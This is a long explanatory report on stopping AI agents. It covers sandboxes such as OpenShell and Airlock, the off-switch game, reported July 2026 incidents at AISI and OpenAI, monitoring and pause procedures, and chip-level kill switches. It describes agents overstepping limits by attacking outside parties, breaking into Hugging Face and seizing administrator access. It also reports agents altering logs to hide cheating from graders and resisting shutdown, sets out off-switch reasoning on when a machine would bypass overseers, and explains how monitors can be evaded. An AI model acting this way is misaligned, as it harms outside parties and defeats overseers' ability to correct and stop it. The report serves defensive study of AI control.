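All this holds only if every action passes through the gate, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, its actions bypass the gate. Khan therefore used the Linux kernel to block all network connections from the tools except the one to SoundGate. A forgotten tool then produces an error when it first tries to connect elsewhere, so the developer finds out. Blocking network connections doesn't stop a tool from writing to a shared file that another program acts on, so he needed further kernel restrictions for files and for communication between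 local programs.

Khan, an independent researcher and the preprint's only author, designed both the tests and the product that passes them. He repeated the tests in at least three environments and made his programs available for reviewers to check, but other researchers have not yet confirmed most of the results. His mathematical proofs cover a model of SoundGate's core. He compared the model's behaviour with that of the actual code over 12 million operations, which is good evidence but not proof that the two match. The claim that parallel branches keep running during a pause is the easiest to check, because the test needs only a short program and no AI model. The failure rates depend much more on his choice of tasks and workflow.

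### OpenShell and Airlock

A check on an agent's tool calls can miss what a tool does once it is running. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a harness rule that might forbid an agent from saving changes to a project's history before running the tests. If the agent writes a script that saves the changes and later runs it, the harness detects only a request to run a script. Their system enforces such rules in the Linux kernel with eBPF, so the rules also cover the processes that a tool starts. On 361 personal assistant tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it.

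OpenShell, from the chip company Nvidia, keeps the agent in a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts which files, machines and networks a program can reach. A separate program, the supervisor, controls the way out. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe what happens when an agent tries to connect to another computer:

1. A small program in the sandbox, the broker, intercepts the attempt with a system-call filter and passes it to the supervisor.
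2. The supervisor checks the destination against rules that the user has set.
3. If the rules allow it, the supervisor adds any password or key the agent needs, opens the connection and relays the data.

An outer barrier blocks every network route out of the sandbox except the broker, so bypassing the broker is not enough to get out. Neither the model nor the harness controls whether the rules apply.

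The supervisor and the sandbox may still be two containers on the same machine, so an agent that escapes its container may be able to change the supervisor's rules or logs. This has been a practical concern since the incidents of July 2026. Airlock, a prototype by researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, therefore puts the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines. The processor and its firmware prevent the agent's virtual machine and the host's operating system from reading the supervisor's memory. The agent's virtual machine has no network connection or disk of its own, only two simulated devices, one for files and one for communication. The supervisor's virtual machine operates both.

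Even an agent that takes over its own virtual machine's kernel should be unable to change the rules, read the stored passwords or alter the log, provided the processor, its firmware and the supervisor's software have no exploitable faults. The host still decides when each virtual machine runs, so the computer's owner can stop the agent without its cooperation. On a small development board, Airlock reduced the agent's data transfer rate by 51 to 70%, though Abdollahi and colleagues expect this to matter little for typical agent tasks.

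Airlock does not prevent an agent from misusing a service it has permission to use. Yue's agent needed access to her email, so a rule that only listed permitted addresses would have allowed the deletions. Read-only access or an approval step for each deletion could have stopped them.

### The off-switch game

A very capable agent might also try to prevent people from stopping it, because it cannot finish its task once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple mathematical model to show when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

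The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. The robot moves first and is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

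Suppose the robot believes the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6. Acting at once is worth

½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2.

A perfect overseer would allow the action when it is worth +10 and switch the robot off when it is worth −6. Deferring is then worth

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5,

so the robot does best by leaving the switch working. The same is true for any beliefs about *U*. A perfect overseer always obtains the larger of *U* and 0, which on average can't be worse than always acting or never acting. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

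Real overseers make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *p*, whichever value the action has. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *p*, and a bad one with probability *p*, so deferring is worth

½ × 10(1 − *p*) + ½ × (−6*p*) = 5 − 8*p*.

This is more than 2 only when *p* is below 0.375. If the human is wrong more often than that, a robot that cares only about the human's interests does better, by its own estimate, by bypassing the human.

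The more confident the robot is, the more accurate the human has to be for deferring to be worthwhile. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is worth +10, acting has an expected value of 9.2 and deferring has an expected value of 9.5 − 9.8*p*, where *p* is the human's error rate. The robot therefore defers only if the human errs less than about 3% of the time. A robot that is completely certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring, and loses something if the human ever makes a mistake.

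Later work makes more general assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the original analysis for describing the robot's beliefs and the human's errors with specific, unrealistic formulas. It works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates a preference and the robot uses it to estimate what the human wants. If the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants, and even then it may not. The 2025 analysis assumes that both players know the robot's starting beliefs, which is unlikely in practice.

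A more basic objection is that the robot must already have the right goal. It defers only because the human may know better what is good for the human. A machine with some other goal, such as finishing a task regardless of the consequences, would have no such reason. Even a robot with the right goal can fail to defer if a programming or training error has made it confident of something false, because it will take the human's objection for a mistake. The robot may also become less uncertain as it learns, which would weaken its reason to defer.

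Today's language models are not built to calculate these values explicitly. Their response to a stop message depends on their training and the rest of the text they receive, so the game does not predict what an OpenClaw agent will do. It is more useful as a warning to designers that a machine may have less reason to accept a stop when it is confident in its goal or when its overseer is unreliable.

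The game also assumes that the human's decision takes full effect. In the shop example, the customer would still receive the email even if the model proposed the refund, waited for the manager and accepted the rejection.

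## Stopping AI agents during the test incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute and, separately, at OpenAI began to act against people and companies outside the tests. Both organisations ran the agents on their own computers and could end the runs at any time, but the institute's agents had been active for about three days before anyone stopped them, and OpenAI's for much longer.

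### Three days at the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent offered malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it.

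The agents did this from inside their virtual machines and never tried to escape them. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities.

The behaviour began on Saturday 25 July. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reading the agent's records within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. Detection took about three days and stopping took at most an hour, so stopping the runs immediately after the alert would have shortened the episode by less than 2%.

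The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected an unusual data transfer. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the agents' actions as they happened. If the agent had written to the same people over an ordinary connection, it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

People outside AISI limited the harm in the meantime. The project's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being careful.

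One agent had also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse. Later agents found and used these. Ending the first agent's run would have left its messages in place for the others, so AISI also had to work with GitHub, the website that hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left there.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

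The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems while attempting ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that could not solve their task looked for the answer elsewhere, and some inferred that Hugging Face might have it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. Each had its own sandbox, but they shared their discoveries on a message board they had improvised on one of OpenAI's internal servers.

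Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI observes an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that they do not need to stop the run. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over the internal server. They take it offline and rebuild it. |
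| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, copy private data and code, and obtain passwords and keys. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
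| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly. |

Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring software used a language model to sort security signals, and several signals together revealed the attack. The company closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

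It is unclear when Hugging Face detected the intrusion. On Thursday 16 July, it wrote that it had done so "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The last action that Hugging Face recovered was on Monday 13 July, so detection would have been at the weekend.

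Hugging Face could only block the agents from its own systems. Stopping them was up to OpenAI, which didn't yet know that the agents were responsible, so they continued for another six days and turned to OpenAI's own network.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised during this exchange that both companies were investigating the same incident.

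### From the alert to the last copy

OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, took full control of a machine outside their sandbox and created an administrator account. Some of the secrets were credentials for the security tool that raised the alert. Using them to disable the tool could have made another alert less likely.

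OpenAI found that its agents had sometimes tried to alter their own logs to hide cheating from the test's automatic grader. It reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors and graders use, and that it found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. In some laboratory experiments, models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

After the test was stopped, responders spent the first hours of 20 July removing 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabling 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Finding every copy of the models took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the research model mainly responsible for the attack, along with the related models. But on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it had to shut down another version from the same family, which had seen little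 use.

What the agents left behind also remained after their runs ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that on 19 July, agents using a different model found key material from earlier agents and used it to make themselves administrators again. Two weeks earlier, rebuilding the internal server had erased the message board, but the research model had learned to use such a board during training, and its agents had a new one by 8 July. Like Mars Pathfinder's resets, the rebuild left the cause of the problem in place.

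Ending the runs also could not recover the data, because the agents had already downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and copied some private data into public datasets.

### The alert of 27 June

Unlike the staff at Knight Capital, who did not act on the 97 warning emails, OpenAI's responders investigated the alert of 27 June. They traced it to the right test and discovered that agents were using an internal server as a message board. But the on-call staff advised, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, that the run did not need to be stopped.

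OpenAI's report does not give their reasons. One likely difficulty is that the agents were taking a hacking test. The alert was about a network scan, which agents in such a test normally attempt, at least inside the sandbox. For a hacking agent, there is no measure of normal behaviour as simple as the photo converter's usual two seconds per job.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not appreciate the significance of the message board, although one of its teams had seen message-board activity in May.

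OpenAI already had software that checks a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that the model writes out as it works, for signs of misbehaviour, but the company had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was more critical, calling close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

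OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitoring system would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI is assessing its own product here, and it had already used the investigation to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. They may do worse on an incident that looks different. Paging the security team also does not by itself stop the agents, as the alert of 27 June showed.

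Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of how it detected and stopped the agents on 19 and 20 July. The security company CrowdStrike helped to validate the findings, but OpenAI had engaged it. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent review of the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

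### Thirty minutes to alert, thirty to pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a new procedure:

1. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. When a detector finds a possible problem, it passes the case to larger automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions, the available reasoning and the order of events.
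3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system brings concerning activity to light.
4. If the system finds that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the last step, staff must pause a run if they are still unsure about it after half an hour. The usual default is to leave it going, as unsure staff could do on 27 June. If the new rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, staff would have paused the run by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

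The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, though this varies widely between tests. OpenAI requires it whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during a test or during *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. OpenAI also requires it for all tool use by Astra, a more capable model that the company was then preparing to release.

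The two 30-minute periods add up to an hour. In that time, an agent that takes one action every ten seconds would complete 360 actions, and a hundred such agents would complete 36,000. The real agents seem to have been slower. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions they took over four and a half days, an average of about 163 an hour for all the agents together, though it may not have recovered everything.

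Whether an hour is short enough depends on the harm. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines, so a pause after one hour would have prevented much of the damage. But an agent can send a harmful email or delete a database with one action, and only a check before the action, such as the approval steps in agent frameworks, can prevent that.

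The hour also starts only when the monitors find something. Forlini points out that, according to research at Anthropic and elsewhere, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what it is doing. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. The monitors also examine actions, which should help, but an agent they miss can keep working indefinitely.

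OpenAI is also building software to end a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. The software resembles a watchdog timer that waits for a response from people instead of a program. In the longer term, OpenAI wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases and milder responses for less serious ones.

### False alarms and delay

A procedure that pauses agents whenever staff are unsure will pause many that are doing nothing wrong. Suppose a company runs agents 10,000 times a week, and five of those runs become dangerous. Its monitor flags all five, but it also flags 1% of the harmless runs, or about 100, so about 95% of its alerts are false.

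Pausing can still be the right policy. Suppose a needless pause costs $5,000 in idle computers and lost time, while leaving a dangerous run going for another hour causes $1 million of damage on average. Pausing after every alert costs

100 × $5,000 = $500,000 a week,

while letting every flagged run continue costs

5 × $1,000,000 = $5,000,000 a week.

The company should therefore pause after every alert, even though most alerts are false. If the monitor flagged 10% of the harmless runs instead, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a week, and pausing after every alert would also cost $5 million. At higher rates, the company would do better to improve the monitor or have people examine alerts before pausing a run.

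These figures are invented, and they leave out the effect on staff. A thousand alerts a week is one every ten minutes, day and night, and no team could properly investigate each one in half an hour. Staff may start to dismiss alerts without looking closely, much as the Therac-25's operators became used to pressing "P". Too many false alarms can therefore make them slower to stop a dangerous run.

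OpenAI has good reason to ask for a pause first, since a harmless agent can then resume. Automatic shutdown would stop an agent up to 30 minutes sooner, preventing up to 180 actions at the rate above, but it leaves no chance to clear a false alarm first. With the monitor in the example, it would end about 20 harmless runs for every dangerous one. It makes more sense for a few kinds of alert, such as an agent gaining administrator access outside its sandbox, where a false alarm is unlikely and a half-hour delay could allow serious harm.

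OpenAI also paused work in which no agent was known to be misbehaving. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running its most capable models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Forlini, this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, partly because OpenAI thought Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Such a pause does not depend on detecting a particular agent, and it gives engineers time to improve isolation and monitoring, but it also delays harmless work.

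### Cutting the network and the link to the model

On 20 August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that run AI agents. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes its recommendation that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately. The NCSC adds that this may take more than stopping the agent's process, and recommends controls that can also cut network access and the agent's connection to the model.

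Each of these stops a different part of the agent:

| What the operator cuts | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | The loop that carries out the model's requests | Programs the agent has already started |
| Network access | New effects on other organisations' machines | Work on the local machine, and programs already running elsewhere |
| The link to the model | New decisions by the agent | Commands and scripts the agent has already started |

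The second and third are especially useful when the operator doesn't know where all the agents are. OpenAI's agents were spread over many sandboxes but relied on a few models. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all use of the research model responsible for most of the attack, which would also have stopped any agents using it that responders had not yet found. However, the agents had placed programs on Hugging Face's machines that fetched new commands every few seconds. Cutting off the model would not have removed those programs, although they would soon have run out of new commands.

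The NCSC also gives advice on detection, such as running early experiments in office hours, when more people are available to supervise. Weekends were a problem in both incidents. AISI's agents began misbehaving on a Saturday, much of the attack on Hugging Face took place over a weekend, and OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 19 July came on a Saturday and a Sunday.

The NCSC also wants outsiders to be able to tell whose agent they are dealing with, for example from its network address or a label on its messages. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it five days before OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility. A clear label might have let Hugging Face contact OpenAI while the attack was still under way. But a label works only if the agent keeps it, and OpenAI's agents sent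 much of their traffic through other companies' services.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* also lists recommendations that each agent have its own identity and that named people be responsible for it. These measures would make it easier to work out which agent to stop and who may decide to stop it.

### Commercial kill switches

Security companies have begun to sell tools for stopping AI agents. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch, which lets a company's security team shut down an agent on the machine where it runs, prevent it from restarting and cut it off from the company's network.

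Ariel Parnes, chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than "knowing which one to stop, in time" and proving afterwards what it did.

AISI's incident supports his view, since its staff needed about three days to notice the problem and no more than an hour to end it. OpenAI's incident also supports it to some extent, because the company was still finding copies of the models ten days after the alert. But on 19 July more than five hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. The responders had to work out which test the activity belonged to. OpenAI has since begun to build tools that can halt tests company-wide by type of agent, task or workload. A better switch would probably have saved some of the five hours, though how much is unknown because OpenAI has not published an hour-by-hour account of the response.

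A company's kill switch also can stop only the agents on its own machines and network. Hugging Face could not have used its own to stop OpenAI's agents, even after detecting the attack.

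## Limits built into AI chips and data centres

A limit built into AI chips would apply no matter who owned the computers, whereas a company's own kill switch works only on its own machines. Large AI models run on many specialised processors, mostly *GPUs* from Nvidia, which need a lot of electricity, cooling and fast links to one another. Someone can copy a model to another site in hours, but the copy is useful only if that site has suitable chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, points out that a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. If those countries agreed, every new advanced chip could contain a limit.

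A circuit also has the advantage that the Therac-20's interlocks had, because a faulty or hostile program cannot edit it.

Most of the designs began as ways to stop smugglers from getting around US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. They are therefore meant mainly to resist the chip's owner, who can open the chip and attack it with laboratory tools. An AI agent normally has no such tools, but it can do a lot of damage in an hour. A design can be far more tamper-resistant than it needs to be against an agent and still act much too slowly to stop one.

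### A chip that needs a licence

CNAS proposed putting a *security module* in each AI chip for data centres. This protected circuit would check whether the chip has up-to-date built-in software and a current operating licence, and would block the chip if either check failed. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, works out a harder version to defeat, with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block controls some simple but essential job, such as addition or passing data in the right direction, and works as follows:

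1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero, so it refuses to do its job.
2. The block generates a long random number and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence for that number and sends the licence back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuit. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance.
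5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops working again.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The public key can only check signatures, so an attacker who reads it out of the chip still cannot forge a licence. Someone who wanted to run the chip without a licence would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip.

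The authoriser holds the private key. Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be, but mentions national regulators and countries that have signed an agreement. Petrie also suggests requiring several parties to sign together. Anyone who stole the key could license any chip indefinitely. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop permanently.

The chip also stops if it loses contact with the authoriser. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. But a network failure would also stop the chips of law-abiding owners, so he recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup.

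The longer a chip's licence lasts, the longer it can take to stop the chip by refusing renewal. Suppose 10,000 chips have seven-day licences, with renewals spread evenly over the week, and the authoriser decides to refuse all further renewals. Each chip runs until its current licence expires, so some stop within minutes and others run for almost another week. About 1,430 chips stop each day, and half are still running after three and a half days. After 13 hours, about the time OpenAI's agents took to gain administrator access at Hugging Face, more than 90% of the chips would still be running.

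With one-hour licences, all the chips would stop within an hour if renewals ended. But each chip would need 168 renewals a week, and any network failure longer than an hour would stop them all.

Petrie's allowance also counts operations rather than time. If a licence covers seven days of work at full speed, a chip running at half speed can make it last fourteen. But the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so anyone who switches the chip off, even briefly, ends its licence early.

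No AI chip yet works this way, although parts of the design exist. CNAS (2024) found that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already had many of the necessary features, and that companies used hardware licences in some commercial products. It also cites a Wired report that in November 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security demonstrated a way to restrict the use of an AI model with an Intel processor's security module. Commercial security modules don't usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop modules that could, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still lists protection against tampering as an open problem. Older chips would remain in use for years after more secure ones became available.

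A later proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), would make the mechanism more flexible by attaching a separate "guarantee processor" to each AI chip. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip has done and what it will be able to do. Two countries that don't trust each other might use it to check that both are keeping to an agreement.

### Location checks

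A location check can show that a chip has left the country where it is supposed to be. In one version, ping-based verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A chip in Shanghai could not reply within 10 milliseconds to a server in Singapore, about 3,800 km away. The reply must also be signed with a key inside the chip, or another machine could answer in its place.

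CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, compared several methods and preferred this one, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It recommends that an independent organisation certified by the US Commerce Department run the servers, since chip companies would have a conflict of interest. The system does not disable a chip that stops replying, but the missing replies give inspectors a lead. CSET expects location checks to be affordable and to make smuggling more expensive, but warns that policymakers have given too little attention to their shortcomings.

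Nvidia already uses a weaker system. Its Fleet Intelligence software runs on a customer's servers and reports the condition and location of the GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia had developed software that estimates location partly from network delays. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip. It was also of little use against smugglers while customers could decline to install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would become compulsory for *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines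 attached*.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that a company can rent chips in another country without importing any. An AI agent's operator can do the same.

### Limits on links between chips

To train a large model, thousands of chips each do part of the calculation and constantly exchange results. A manufacturer could limit such training by building chips that communicate at full speed only within a small fixed group. Each group could still do useful work, but a large training system made of many groups would be slow. Because the manufacturer fixes the limit in advance, it does not depend on anyone holding a key or on the chips receiving a signal, but nobody can tighten it later in an emergency.

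Export rules have produced a simple form of this limit. In October 2022, the United States restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast links. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and later sold the H800, a similarly slowed H100. The US government stopped using link speed as a test in October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s by arranging the work around the slower links. A much stricter limit might work better, but it would mainly affect training. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, so an agent that is already misbehaving could continue inside one group of chips.

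### A trigger from an external monitor

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a GPU that runs until it receives an order to stop, whereas a licensed chip stops unless it receives permission. The design adds a small circuit that watches data on its way to the GPU's memory, at a point that neither the operating system nor the AI model can observe. To intervene, a trusted monitor outside the GPU sends a 64-byte coded trigger. The circuit checks the trigger against a secret key and uses a counter to reject old triggers. If the trigger is valid, the circuit disables the GPU's computing or slows it down.

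The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or about 1.4 millionths of a second on a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second, compared with up to seven days for the licence. The monitor still has to detect the problem first.

The monitor and the chip share the same secret key, so an attacker who extracts it from the chip could forge triggers, which is a disadvantage compared with Petrie's design. If a fault or an attacker blocks the trigger, Forzani's chip keeps running, whereas a comparable failure in Petrie's design stops the chip. Forzani experimented with hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking sentences for the model to process, presumably to make it harder to block. But he found that statistical analysis could identify the sentences as unusual, and that the program that decoded them did not look like a model's normal work.

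Forzani tested his circuit on two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, using circuit descriptions detailed enough for engineers to simulate or manufacture a chip. In the tests, the circuit accepted genuine triggers and rejected repeated ones. This is good evidence that its logic works, but it doesn't show how well a manufactured chip would resist physical attack.

### Nvidia Sentry

Nvidia launched Sentry on 28 September 2026. It runs on the BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles network traffic, and acts on an AI agent's connections. Some of the press described it as a hardware kill switch, but it does not switch off a GPU. Agents run on ordinary processors in OpenShell, Nvidia's sandbox, and Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) places Sentry one layer below OpenShell, in the infrastructure.

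In Nvidia's recommended data-centre design, the BlueField-4 sits on the only path between the agents and the model. Nvidia (2026) describes two main components. The first intercepts and decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against the operator's rules. The second reads the memory of the agent's environment from outside, which can reveal that someone has altered the software there. If an agent breaks a rule, Sentry can block the request or quarantine the agent, which Nvidia says happens within milliseconds.

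An agent that escaped its sandbox and took over the machine, including OpenShell's supervisor, would still have to get past the BlueField-4, which is a separate processor. The agent can reach the model only through the BlueField-4, so a complete failure of that processor should also cut the agent off.

However, Sentry's response time of milliseconds is counted only from when it recognises a violation. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* stresses that the operator writes the rules and that it is not yet clear how reliably Sentry detects bad behaviour. Sentry also protects only operators who buy the right hardware. The text of Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* calls Sentry a safety net and not a universal off switch, which is more accurate than the headline.

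### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia is willing to sell a switch that its customers control, but it opposes building one into the GPU for someone else to control. It set out its case in August 2025, shortly after Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. American lawmakers were then proposing location checks.

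Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch is a permanent weakness which hackers or hostile governments could learn to use. Its example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so an attacker who controlled the switch could do enormous damage. The paper also argues that customers abroad may avoid American chips if they believe that Washington can turn them off.

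Supporters of hardware limits had already answered some of this criticism. CNAS (2024) argued that hardware mechanisms can be good or bad depending on their design. It gave as a good example the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and laptops, which blocks unauthorised system software and deters theft while protecting the owner's privacy. CNAS's original proposal also rejected secret monitoring and applied mainly to data-centre chips, so it would not affect most scanners and cars. Petrie proposes using several independently designed types of block, so that one flaw could not unlock the whole chip, and different keys for different batches.

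These replies answer the first argument fairly well. A published licensing scheme is not a secret back door, and it has no "off" command for a hacker to steal. But it creates a new way to cause a shutdown, because an attacker could cut the chips off from the authoriser for longer than their licences last, or destroy the keys. Hospitals that rent computing power from a data centre would then lose it along with everyone else. Petrie accepts that a flaw in the blocks could also stop legitimate work.

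Better engineering would not remove the concern about trust, because if an American regulator can refuse to renew a licence, a foreign customer depends on that regulator even when the mechanism works perfectly. Sharing the key among several countries would help, but they would need time to agree before they could stop anything. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips abroad without conditions, which is a reason to examine its claims carefully, though not to dismiss them.

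### The chip-security bills

Congress has focused on locating chips and has not required a way to switch them off. The main bill, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* lists its main provisions: location verification for advanced chips, a requirement that manufacturers report credible signs of smuggling, and a government study of further safeguards.

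The committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, hardware or physical, and periodic audits at the customer's site would also count. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a year is too long and that an owner who expects an inspection can move the chips beforehand. Her second objection is strong, since inspectors can easily prevent this by arriving unannounced.

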